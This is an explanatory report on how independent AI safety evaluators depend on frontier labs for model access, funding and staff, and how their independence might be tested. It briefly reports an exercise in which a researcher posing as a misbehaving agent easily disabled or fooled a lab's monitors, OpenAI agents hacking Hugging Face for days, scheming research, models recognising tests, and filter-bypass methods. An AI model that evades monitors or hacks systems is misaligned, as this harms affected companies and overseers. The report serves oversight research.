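# How independent AI safety organizations depend on frontier labs for access, money and staff

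## The outside organizations and what they need from the labs

Independent AI safety organizations are nonprofits, academic groups and firms that study the dangers of advanced AI, or check how AI companies handle them, without being part of such a company. They mostly watch the frontier labs (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others), which train the most capable AI models. The outside organizations are tiny next to the labs, and most need something from a lab or from people close to one. They need models to test and sometimes the lab's own records. They also need money, some of which comes from the labs or their shareholders, and staff with skills that are scarce outside the labs.

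These ties became a political issue in 2026. The US federal process for checking frontier models is voluntary, and Curi's Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) described companies and officials contending over who should do the checking. Some White House officials and AI executives told Axios that the existing safety groups are too close to the top companies. Illinois, by contrast, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028, under a law its governor signed in July, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

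### Who the outside organizations are

Evaluators test a lab's models or examine its safety practices. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. It measures what agents can do. More recently, it has also studied whether they might take actions that no human intended. METR began inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and took its current name in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*.

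Apollo Research, also founded in 2023, looks for what it calls scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not want. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and ran evaluations "for all major labs" in 2025, according to its *About Apollo*. SecureBio covers biology. Its Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model has a virologist's practical laboratory knowledge, and frontier models now outscore human experts on it. The labs rely on such tests, and in its *2025 in Review*, SecureBio counted citations in the safety documents of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Transluce builds open-source tools that let others inspect models. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026 to audit the companies as well as their models.

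Research nonprofits do more original research than the evaluators and less checking. Redwood Research developed "AI control", a set of methods for using a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its developer. FAR.AI's work includes robustness and deception, and GovAI studies policy. Some of the nonprofits' work overlaps with the evaluators'. In August 2026, two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist published a joint investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents had spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* lists that investigation alongside advisory work for Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

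University groups overlap with the nonprofits too. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, is also an assistant professor at Berkeley, according to *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile by MATS, a nonprofit that trains new safety researchers. An academic post gives researchers a salary that doesn't come from a lab, but it doesn't give them a frontier model to study.

Epoch AI collects data on AI progress, forecasts trends and writes benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. It does not lobby or recommend policies. Raters and advocates take positions, and they can often work with less access to the labs. The Future of Life Institute has a panel of experts grade the labs for its AI Safety Index, and its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) invited each company to supply extra information about its own practices. Not For Private Gain, a campaign concerned with OpenAI's corporate restructuring,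 had to judge the company's compliance from public information, and it complained in its *Sept 2026 update* (2026) that much of what it needed was not public.

A handful of funders support most of these groups. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder in Epoch AI's published accounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and Longview Philanthropy also appear often.

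### Why people choose to work outside

Some researchers who worry about advanced AI choose outside organizations so that they can work on the risks of frontier AI without helping to build it. A lab's safety team would offer them access to the best models, a great deal of computing power and high salaries. But the lab is building the technology that worries them, and work that makes its models more reliable may help it build and sell the next one sooner. The lab also has a say in what its staff publish.

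Others point more to accountability. Transluce wrote in *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI* that society "cannot rely on AI developers to grade their own homework". When it launched, its founders argued that whether a model is safe to release must be a matter of public conversation. FAR.AI wants to work on problems that for-profit developers neglect. OpenAI partly agrees, writing in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organization can ensure that very advanced AI is safe, and that it wanted to support approaches pursued outside the frontier labs.

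Some people work outside the labs for reasons other than opposition to them. Epoch AI's *Funders* describes a staff split over whether advancing AI will be good for the world. Apollo expects frontier AI safety to become a large market and intends to sell into it.

Independence matters to all of these organizations, and most obviously to the evaluators, because their readers usually cannot repeat the work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company will not publish some safety-relevant information because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators see this information instead and report their conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluator rather than the lab, and gains little if the evaluator is in no position to contradict the lab. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they assess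 and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Testing for this independence is hard, because evaluators need access to the company to do their work.

### Access

The most basic form of access is a lab's public API (application programming interface), which any customer can use. A researcher's program sends text to the model and receives its answer, while the model stays on the lab's computers. Researchers call this black-box access because they see only what goes in and what comes out. It is enough for a good deal of research and for many benchmarks, but not for every audit, because a tester who sees only answers may be unable to tell a model that behaves well from one that does so only because it has recognized the test.

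The API does not give access to the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without permission, retrain it and examine its internal workings. Labs closely guard the weights of their strongest models, and outside evaluators rarely have copies.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Evaluators who test a model before its release get an unreleased checkpoint, usually through a private version of the API and often only briefly. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

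Some work requires still deeper access, to internal records of how the company trained a model, how its own staff use it, and what its monitoring systems have caught. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, together with non-public information about their use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also describes findings that nobody could have reached through a public API. While working inside Anthropic for some weeks, a researcher played the part of a misbehaving AI agent and tried to get past the software that watches for such agents. The researcher needed only modest effort to disable or fool the monitors. METR noted as a limitation that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

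In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team the kind of access an employee has, an arrangement known as an embedded assessment. The contract gave Anthropic a redaction right, which let it remove non-public information from what METR published. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic used this right on most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

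Unlike money and staff, access to a lab can come only from that lab. An organization that loses a grant can look for another donor, but if Anthropic closes its internal records, no one else can provide them.

### Money

Labs can fund outside organizations as clients or donors, sometimes through an industry body. FAR.AI charges for its consulting, at market rates where practical, to avoid subsidizing private companies. Epoch AI has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, including developing FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, for OpenAI. OpenAI also gave a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the British government's AI Security Institute created. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several labs founded, supported SecureBio's virology test through its work with the AI Safety Fund, according to the *Latest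 from the FMF*.

Money can also come from a lab's shareholders, who include founders, employees, investors and foundations. When they donate shares, or the proceeds from selling them, the lab pays nothing, but the size of the gift depends on what the lab is worth. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* reported that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, planned to spend $1 billion in 2026 on AI risks and the life sciences.

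Many wealthy donors give through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account into which they put cash or shares in return for an immediate tax deduction. They no longer legally own the assets, but they can still advise the fund, even years later, on which charities should receive them. Epoch AI marks three gifts on its list as coming from such funds, the largest being $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn in January 2025. These labels do not identify the investments that produced the money, so readers cannot tell from them alone whether a gift came from lab shares.

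METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from frontier lab employees. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. In January 2026, Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and raised money from venture investors. Donors still fund its governance work and part of its research. Apollo said it made the change because demand for its evaluations was growing faster than a nonprofit could easily serve (Apollo Research, 2026).

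Organizations that rely on philanthropy can depend on very few donors. The gifts Epoch AI lists from Coefficient Giving since June 2022 total about $47.8 million, roughly 96 percent of all the donations for which Epoch AI states an amount. Redwood's early funding looked similar. By July 2022 it had received over $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's entry *Redwood Research*.

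API credits, which are free or discounted use of a lab's models, fall somewhere between access and money. They can be worth a lot. MATS valued a gift of OpenAI subscriptions at $120,000 in its *Financial Transparency* disclosures. The security writer Ottenheimer (2026) pointed out in *METR DFIR Role* that METR's part of the Hugging Face investigation used roughly $400,000 in credits donated by OpenAI. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, an academic framework by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), counts a foundation grant as the evaluator's own resource because, once the grant is made, the evaluator controls it for the funded period. It counts credits only in part, since the provider can withdraw them at any time.

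### Staff

Testing a frontier model well takes people who know how to get its best performance and how a test can mislead, and many of them work at the labs. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that lab employees are well suited to evaluating models.

Technical staff are expensive to hire. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said that finding excellent researchers and engineers was the main constraint on METR's output, and that because pay at AI companies had soared, fundraising limited recruitment. A METR advertisement that Ottenheimer quoted in September 2026 offered a computer forensics specialist between $402,048 and $578,583, far more than most charities pay.

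People also move in both directions between the labs and outside organizations. An Anthropic employee recently left for METR, and GovAI lists Google DeepMind among the places its 2025 trainees went. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some lab staff (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

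### Four organizations compared

The mix of inputs varies a good deal, even among groups that do similar work.

| Organization | Access | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Internal models at four labs; employee-like access at Anthropic; free tokens | Donations, none from labs or their employees; a small European AI Office contract | Hires include researchers from top PhD programs |
| Apollo Research | Evaluations for all major labs in 2025; joint research with OpenAI | Venture investors and some philanthropy; developing a monitoring product | Recruiting for research and monitoring, with a new San Francisco office |
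| FAR.AI | Some pre-release models, under non-disclosure agreements | Mainly philanthropy; for-profit AI developers may supply at most 10% of revenue | Announced growth from 15 to more than 30 researchers |
| Epoch AI | Model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI | Mainly Coefficient Giving; paid work for several labs | Divided on whether AI progress is good |

Epoch AI also invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks, a tie that fits none of these columns. The stocks are part of a diversified portfolio, and Epoch reasons that the gains would come when its work matters most.

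## What independence means and how to test for it

Epoch AI's stocks give it a reason to want AI companies to do well. That doesn't show that its forecasts favor those companies, much less that any lab controls it. Arguments about independence tend to conflate these claims, so the terms need to be defined first.

### Dependence, conflicts of interest, bias and capture

An organization depends on anyone who can withhold something it needs. An evaluator that cannot work without a lab's unreleased models depends on that lab, even if the evaluator's staff are honest and the lab has been generous so far.

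A conflict of interest is a tie that could sway someone's professional judgment, whether or not it does. Dependence usually creates one, but someone can have a conflict of interest without being dependent. For example, a researcher who inherits Anthropic shares may need nothing from Anthropic, yet she will be richer if her report on the company raises its share price.

Bias is a tendency for judgments to depart from the evidence in one direction. It can work against a lab as well as for it. For example, an evaluator funded by a lab could exaggerate a danger because it is anxious to show that the money has not influenced it.

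An institution meant to check an industry is captured when it comes to serve that industry's interests or adopt its point of view. This can happen without anyone in the institution being corrupt or even aware of it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, warn of both industry capture and ideological capture in AI evaluation. They think the field is vulnerable because it relies on the goodwill of a few companies, and the standards bodies and accreditors that might stabilize it are only now forming.

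Finally, an outside organization may agree with a lab because the lab is right. If a lab concludes that its model cannot help anyone build a virus, an evaluator's own careful tests may support that conclusion, even if the evaluator depends heavily on the lab. Counting an evaluator's favorable reports therefore cannot show that the lab influenced them.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors have long faced a version of this problem, since the company whose accounts they check also pays them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decides whether the auditors of American public companies count as independent. Its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, adopted in 2000, describes independence as a mental state of objectivity and lack of bias. An auditor in that state is independent in fact.

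States of mind are hard to observe, so the SEC added a second test based on outward circumstances. Under 17 CFR 210.2-01(b), the SEC (2021) will not recognize an accountant as independent if the accountant is incapable of objective and impartial judgment, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the accountant is. Auditors call the second test independence in appearance.

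The test is whether an imagined investor who knows all the facts would consider the auditor independent. A secret loan from the client's chief executive could therefore count against the auditor even if nobody had heard of it, but a baseless rumor would not.

The notes to the SEC's rule list four warning signs. An auditor may have an interest that it shares with the client or that conflicts with the client's, check its own work, act as the client's manager or employee, or advocate for the client. Some ties, such as direct investment in a client, end an auditor's independence without any proof of bias, though an auditor who inherits shares in a client has up to 30 days to sell them.

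An auditor's appearance of independence matters even when the accounts are accurate. The SEC quotes the Supreme Court's 1984 explanation that the public must also perceive the accounts as accurate. If investors came to see the auditor as the company's advocate, the audit might lose its value. This reasoning applies even more strongly to an AI evaluation whose evidence readers cannot see.

This test is hard to apply to AI evaluators, however. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that labs typically share non-public information under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Readers who do not know whether an evaluator gave the lab a veto over publication cannot work out what a fully informed person would conclude.

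### Where a lab's power comes from

The SEC's standard separates acceptable ties from unacceptable ones, but it does not measure how much leverage a tie creates. The most useful source on leverage is a body of work in sociology that began with *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962). The paper argued that power is a property of a relationship, so it is meaningless to call someone powerful without saying over whom. A person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another.

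Emerson built his theory on dependence. A depends on B more as A cares more about something B controls, and less as A can get it elsewhere. The cost of getting it elsewhere counts too. B's power over A is the amount of resistance on A's part that B could overcome, and Emerson set it equal to A's dependence on B:

Power of B over A = dependence of A on B

Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's power advantage is the first quantity minus the second. Emerson gave no general units for these quantities and didn't specify exactly how importance and scarcity combine, so the equations help to compare relationships but not to calculate anything.

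He also insisted that power is a potential, which becomes visible only when B demands something that A does not want to do. A lab may have a great deal of power over an evaluator it has never threatened, and years of cordial relations are weak evidence that it does not.

Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, extended these ideas from individuals and groups to organizations, in what became known as resource dependence theory. In addition to importance and the lack of alternatives, they considered the supplier's discretion over who gets the resource. Jaquette, in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, gives the example of electricity. Every organization needs it, but that need gives the electric company little control because it cannot simply refuse to sell to one of them.

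A resource's importance depends on how much of it an organization uses and on its criticality, meaning whether the organization could keep functioning without it. Nienhüser (2008) explains in *Resource Dependence Theory* that a resource can be a very small part of an organization's costs and still be critical.

Free access to a lab's internal records may not appear in an evaluator's accounts, but losing it could easily hurt the evaluator more than losing a replaceable donation worth a fifth of its budget. The lab's power also depends on its discretion to refuse access. A law requiring labs to open their records to any licensed evaluator would reduce that power, even though the records would be as important and as scarce as before.

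An evaluator's independence also depends on how much the lab needs it. Frontier Model Forum (2025) suggests that outside assessments can help to build confidence in a lab's safety claims, add independent methods and supplement the lab's expertise. A lab can hire more experts, but it needs outsiders for independence, though rarely any particular outsider. Anthropic, for instance, has worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up a new evaluation practice, according to Kalkar and colleagues, and each new evaluator gives a lab another alternative to the existing ones. An evaluator the public already trusts is harder to replace. Its endorsement is also valuable only while people believe it could have refused, which gives the lab a reason not to bully it openly.

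Two organizations that depend on each other equally still have power over each other. Gulati and Sytch (2007) discuss Casciaro and Piskorski's distinction between the asymmetry in a relationship and the joint dependence of the two sides. Emerson had similarly argued that two parties who need each other badly can each exert profound control over the other. A lab and an evaluator might become so useful to each other that neither wants to upset the arrangement, even though neither is more powerful.

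Emerson described four ways the weaker side can restore the balance of power. An evaluator could care less about what the lab controls, perhaps by turning to research that needs only public models. It could find another supplier. It could make the lab value its work more. Or it could join other evaluators in refusing to work below certain minimum terms, so that the lab has nobody else to turn to.

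He separated all of these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values until compliance stops hurting, even if the imbalance itself stays the same. An evaluator's staff may resent a lab's first deletions from their reports, and a few reports later feel that the deleted material was never very important. They may be right. But if they came to feel this way because it made the relationship bearable, dependence has turned into capture, and they would sincerely deny that anyone had pressured them. Nienhüser reports that Pfeffer and Salancik also expected giving way to invite further demands, because the stronger party takes past success as a sign that it will succeed again.

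Nienhüser judged the theory empirically well confirmed, but *More than a Metaphor* (2013) takes up the worry that it had become little more than an appealing metaphor, citing Pfeffer's introduction to the book's 2003 edition. Nienhüser also identified a gap that is more troublesome here. Pfeffer and Salancik described many ways organizations respond to pressure, but did not work out when they will comply and when they will resist. Their theory helps to locate a lab's leverage over an evaluator, but it doesn't show whether the evaluator ever gave in.

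### The counterfactual test and the four questions

An evaluator gave in to a lab if it would have chosen differently had the lab's preference been different and the evidence the same. Suppose it left a troubling result out of its report. It gave in if it would have included the result had the lab not minded, but not if it left the result out because the experiment was badly designed.

An outside organization is an extension of a lab if its agenda, findings or publications follow the lab's preferences because the lab could withdraw something the organization needs. An organization that takes up a lab's suggestion because it is a good one is therefore not an extension, nor is one that depends on a lab for its survival but would publish the same things regardless. An organization can also be an extension in only one respect, for example if it lets a lab steer its agenda but reports honestly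 on whatever it studies. Whether dependence has turned outside safety groups into extensions is a contested empirical question.

Researchers can't observe what an evaluator would have done if a lab had wanted something different. The closest they can get is to compare, for example, how the evaluator treats similar evidence from two labs that want different things, or what it published before and after a lab changed its position. Even good comparisons will miss the studies that nobody proposed because everyone knew the lab would object. It can also be hard to separate the effect of a lab's preference from the effect of new evidence. If a lab asks an evaluator to withhold a passage that could help someone make a weapon, and the evaluator looks into the danger and agrees, it has learned something new about the danger as well as what the lab wants.

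Four questions are easier to answer, and between them they cover most of the ways in which a lab's preference could make a difference.

One test of independence is whether the organization can choose its own questions. An evaluator whose contract covers only biological risk can report honestly on that risk and still miss a serious problem with the model's hacking skills. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria, so that they do more than validate the methods a company has already picked.

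One test of independence is whether an organization can get the evidence it needs. As Adan and colleagues note, labs decide who gets access to their models and in what form. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights before a review begins. Otherwise, a lab might restrict access partway through or prevent evaluators from following up on a concern.

Can it publish what it finds? This has to include unfavorable findings, and preferably a statement of what the lab removed.

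One test of an organization's independence is whether it could continue its main work, and not merely stay solvent, after a break with the lab. Brundage and colleagues mention a financial benchmark from other fields, where concern typically starts once one client supplies 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's annual fees. No such percentage exists for access. They add that paying an evaluator the same fee whatever it finds does not remove the problem, because the evaluator may still suspect that future work or continued access depends on a favorable result.

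### Three invented cases

An evaluator might earn 60 percent of its income from one lab and have a contract that lets it publish whatever it likes. It might then publicly report that the lab's new model can hide its intentions from the lab's monitors, and advise the lab not to release the model.

A second evaluator takes no money from the lab and has full access to its records, but it needs the lab's permission to publish anything.

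Another group has no ties to the lab through money, special access or former employees. Its staff happen to share the lab's view that very powerful AI is coming soon whatever anyone does, and that careful companies should build it first. The group studies the lab's published safety plan and finds it reasonable.

| Question | Paid evaluator | Unpaid evaluator | Group without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
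| Can it choose its questions? | Partly, since the lab commissions the work | Yes | Yes |
| Can it get the evidence? | Yes, for the work the lab commissions | Yes | Only public evidence |
| Can it publish what it finds? | Yes | Only with the lab's permission | Yes |
| Can it survive a break with the lab? | Probably not | It would stay solvent but lose this line of work | Yes |

A test based on money would fail the paid evaluator and pass the other two, yet only the paid evaluator has publicly contradicted the lab. A reasonable person who knew about the 60 percent would still doubt its independence, with good reason, even if it was independent in fact on this occasion. It may not have been, since the lab might already have decided to delay the model and welcomed an outside reason to do so. One critical report is also limited evidence about the next, which the evaluator will write knowing whether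 the lab renewed its contract.

The unpaid evaluator would pass the money test, and its staff may be as objective as the SEC requires. Suppose they write ten reports, five favorable and five unfavorable, and the lab permits publication of all the favorable ones but only one of the others. Readers then see six reports, of which five, or 83 percent, are favorable, when the true share is half. The published record is badly biased even though no one at the evaluator has changed a judgment to suit the lab. The counterfactual test catches this only if it is applied to publications as well as findings, because the four missing reports would have appeared if the lab had not minded. This evaluator's findings are therefore independent of the lab, but its publications are not.

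That arrangement would fail a test of publication rights, but the group without ties would pass that test and almost any other test of its finances or contracts. It also seems to pass the counterfactual test. If the lab stopped believing in its own plan, the group could keep defending it without losing anything the lab controls, so the group is not an extension of the lab.

It is harder to tell whether the group has been captured. Its staff may have weighed the arguments for themselves and reached the same conclusions as the lab, or they may have absorbed the lab's outlook from years of reading its publications, without ever taking a rival view seriously. The group's financial accounts would look the same in either case. It would help to know whether the group has ever stated in advance what would change its mind, and whether it did change its mind when that happened. A review of its reasoning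 by people with quite different assumptions would also help. These checks are slow and inconclusive, but the group's agreement with the lab isn't enough to show capture, because the lab's plan might be reasonable.

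## Access through public interfaces and researcher programs

Most outside researchers have no special arrangement with any lab and use the public API as paying customers. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most third-party assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. These researchers are more independent because they don't need the lab to approve their research questions. But the lab sets the price and the terms of use, and it can close the account or change the model partway through a study.

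### The researcher programs

Labs charge for API use by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. OpenAI and Anthropic each give some researchers credits toward these charges. Both publish their terms, in OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $1,000, valid for 12 months | $1,000, or more in rare cases |
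| Who can apply | Researchers at academic or other research organizations, and nonprofits that do research | Researchers working on AI safety and alignment |
| Topics | Responsible deployment, risk and societal impact | Safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority |
| Who decides | OpenAI, every three months | Anthropic, once a month |
| Models | Public models only | Public models only, without fine-tuning |
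| Exemption from usage policy | None | None through the program |

OpenAI's listed areas of interest include fairness, interpretability and misuse, and it welcomes other suggestions. Anthropic gets thousands of applications a month, reserves the right to reject any for any reason, and doesn't explain its rejections. OpenAI has also begun offering academics free use of ChatGPT, but R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes that program as support for scientific work in general.

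The credits probably give the labs little influence over established groups. In Emerson's terms, they are neither very important nor hard to replace, because a thousand dollars is a small part of most research budgets and, as Anthropic points out, anyone can buy the same access. They matter more to a student with no research budget, who has a reason to pick a topic the lab likes. Neither program helps researchers in countries where the lab doesn't offer its API.

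### What an evaluation costs

Simple tests can be very cheap. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of how emotional language affects models' decisions, made 16,564 calls to eight inexpensive models for a total of $5.35.

Agents cost far more to test, because they work through many steps and usually reread the earlier ones each time. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that help with everyday tasks, used roughly 100 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens per model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, gives the price of Claude Fable 5.1 as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A run of that size on Fable 5.1 would therefore cost:

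100 × $10 + 50 × $50 = $3,500

A $1,000 grant would reduce the bill for one run from $3,500 to $2,500. Three runs, to check that the first result wasn't luck, would cost $10,500, or $9,500 after the grant. These figures are rough because discounts on repeated input could remove much of the input charge, while newer models sometimes produce more output. Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's tests.

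Researchers' actual bills are similar in size. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures whether models can tell they are being tested, puts the cost of replicating its work at $2,627. One run of *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of scientific agents, cost $3,272 on Claude Fable 5 and $44 on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that scored about 11 points lower.

Standard credit grants cover very little of the cost of the largest evaluations. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), it costs about $9,500 to test one agent on PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks, and repeating each test eight times would have cost about $320,000. A speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, thought that thorough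 and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. For METR's part of the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI donated credits worth about 400 standard grants.

Some researchers cut costs by using subscriptions instead of the API. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests agents on replayed world events, ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 through coding subscriptions at about $220 a month each. The researchers thought the same experiments might have cost ten times as much through the API, so their budget depended on a discount that the labs could end.

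### Usage terms and suspended accounts

A researcher testing whether a model will help someone write malware has to ask it for malware, and the lab's automated filters can flag the request as an attack. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* notes that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibit this kind of research.

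Anthropic's terms also forbid customers from using its services to develop competing products, including "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post on an AI safety forum, argues that Anthropic could use this clause to restrict almost any AI research. Researchers evidently do much of this research with Claude anyway, so they depend on Anthropic not enforcing the clause strictly.

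Labs have suspended researchers' accounts. VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor* quotes a group of researchers who knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. The group considered Midjourney, which makes an image generator, the worst offender. Midjourney had suspended a member of the group, the artist Reid Southen, after he shared images made with its software.

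In a more recent case, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher who had used its tools to examine the software in his own Samsung television. The closure, on October 23, 2026, was for "cyber abuse" and cut him off from a balance of about $500. Eleven days later, OpenAI apologized, admitted that it had closed the account by mistake and restored it, according to a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). An OpenAI employee had already called such blocks mostly accidental and said a fix was coming. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* dates the first reports of these bans to October 12. Claude users reported refusals over the same kind of work, but no bans.

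Anthropic has also banned people doing security work. In chasepd's *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem*, a security worker describes losing access to Claude and its API and then struggling to appeal. This is only the worker's account.

The television case looks like an error and involved no criticism of OpenAI's models, so it is weak evidence that labs punish researchers for unwelcome findings. But a mistaken ban can still ruin a study with a deadline, and researchers who don't know which prompts will trigger a ban may avoid the subject.

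Labs can also slow a study by limiting how quickly each account can send requests. A large test may exceed that limit, but OpenAI lets researchers request a higher one.

### When the lab changes the model

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that secretly weakened its answers to requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. Users could not tell which answers were affected. The company disclosed the policy in a 319-page technical document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

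Anthropic feared speeding up rivals that might lack comparable safeguards. The forum post suggests another reason for secrecy, which is that attackers who see a block know when to try a different wording. Secret limits are still very bad for research. Someone measuring how much Fable 5 could speed up AI research, an important safety question, would have mixed the model's real limits with those Anthropic had imposed. The post's author had talked to many friends in safety research, and almost none could tell whether the safeguards would affect their work.

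Anthropic backed down the next day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company now openly sends such requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, praised the quick change in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* but thought it did not fully restore trust. Outside researchers had no contractual power to force the change, but publicity was enough on this occasion.

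Visible safeguards also make models harder to evaluate. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions. The score was 93 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's safeguards had blocked, and 56 percent when Vals AI counted those questions as failures. The lower score reflects what users get from Fable 5 alone, but neither score measures what the model could do without its safeguards, which matters most if someone steals the model or bypasses the safeguards.

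The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic insisted on keeping every prompt for 30 days. The foundation relies on secret questions and requires every company whose models it tests to agree not to retain them. Anthropic keeps prompts for up to two years if its systems flag a violation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic admits wrong tradeoff after invisibly throttling rival AI researchers*.

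A lab can also withdraw a model. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5 was unavailable by June 16, a week after its release. Any outside study still using it would have had to stop. Routine retirement of older models also disrupts research, though more gradually. Once a lab switches off a model, outsiders can't repeat experiments on it. If a later team gets a different result from the replacement, it may not know whether the first team made a mistake or the models differ.

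Labs also decide what information researchers receive along with a model's answer. Some models write out their reasoning before answering, and a lab can hide this text or return only a summary. Researchers then can't check the full text for signs that the model treated the prompt as a possible test. A lab can also withhold log-probabilities, which show how likely each possible next token was according to the model. Without them, a researcher may have to pay to run the same question hundreds of times to estimate what one response could have shown.

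### What an interface cannot show

Adan and colleagues argue that even if labs never suspended anyone's access, evaluators confined to an API couldn't rigorously test many properties relevant to safety, however freely they designed their tests. They draw on *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues.

A tester who has a model's weights can calculate which small changes to a prompt are most likely to defeat a safeguard. The tester can also retrain a copy of the model to see whether it has a dangerous skill that it normally refuses to use, or examine its internal activity for signs of deception. Ordinary API access allows none of this, though some labs sell limited forms of retraining.

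Outsiders restricted to an interface can disprove a lab's claim that its model is secure, but they can rarely confirm it. The forum post mentions a method from Britain's AI Security Institute that found ways past Anthropic's safety filters by repeatedly changing prompts and watching which ones the filters flagged. A single success like this proves that a safeguard can fail, but a month of failed attempts is much weaker evidence that it works, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

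### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues' *Position: A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that labs protect good-faith safety research, including red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), from lawsuits and account suspensions. Longpre and colleagues consider the labs' own researcher programs a poor substitute because they have too little money, represent too few communities and are not independent of the companies' interests.

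One objection is that criminals could call themselves researchers. The proposal covers only good-faith work, so somebody has to decide who qualifies. If the lab decides, it keeps much of the discretion that the safe harbor is meant to remove. A university or another outside body could vet researchers instead, but labs would then have to accept some users they might have refused.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) endorsed safe harbors for third-party evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want narrower safe harbors that would protect auditors only if they follow established best practices, to avoid leaving a gap in legal liability.

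The two labs' programs still fall well short of the proposal. OpenAI tells suspended researchers to appeal, which helps only after they have lost access. Anthropic runs a bug bounty program for people who study how to defeat its safeguards. It can also exempt outside researchers from its usage policy if they already work closely with an Anthropic employee, who has to start the approval process. The exemption could be very useful, but it rewards the personal ties that make outsiders less independent, and a critic without them can't use it.

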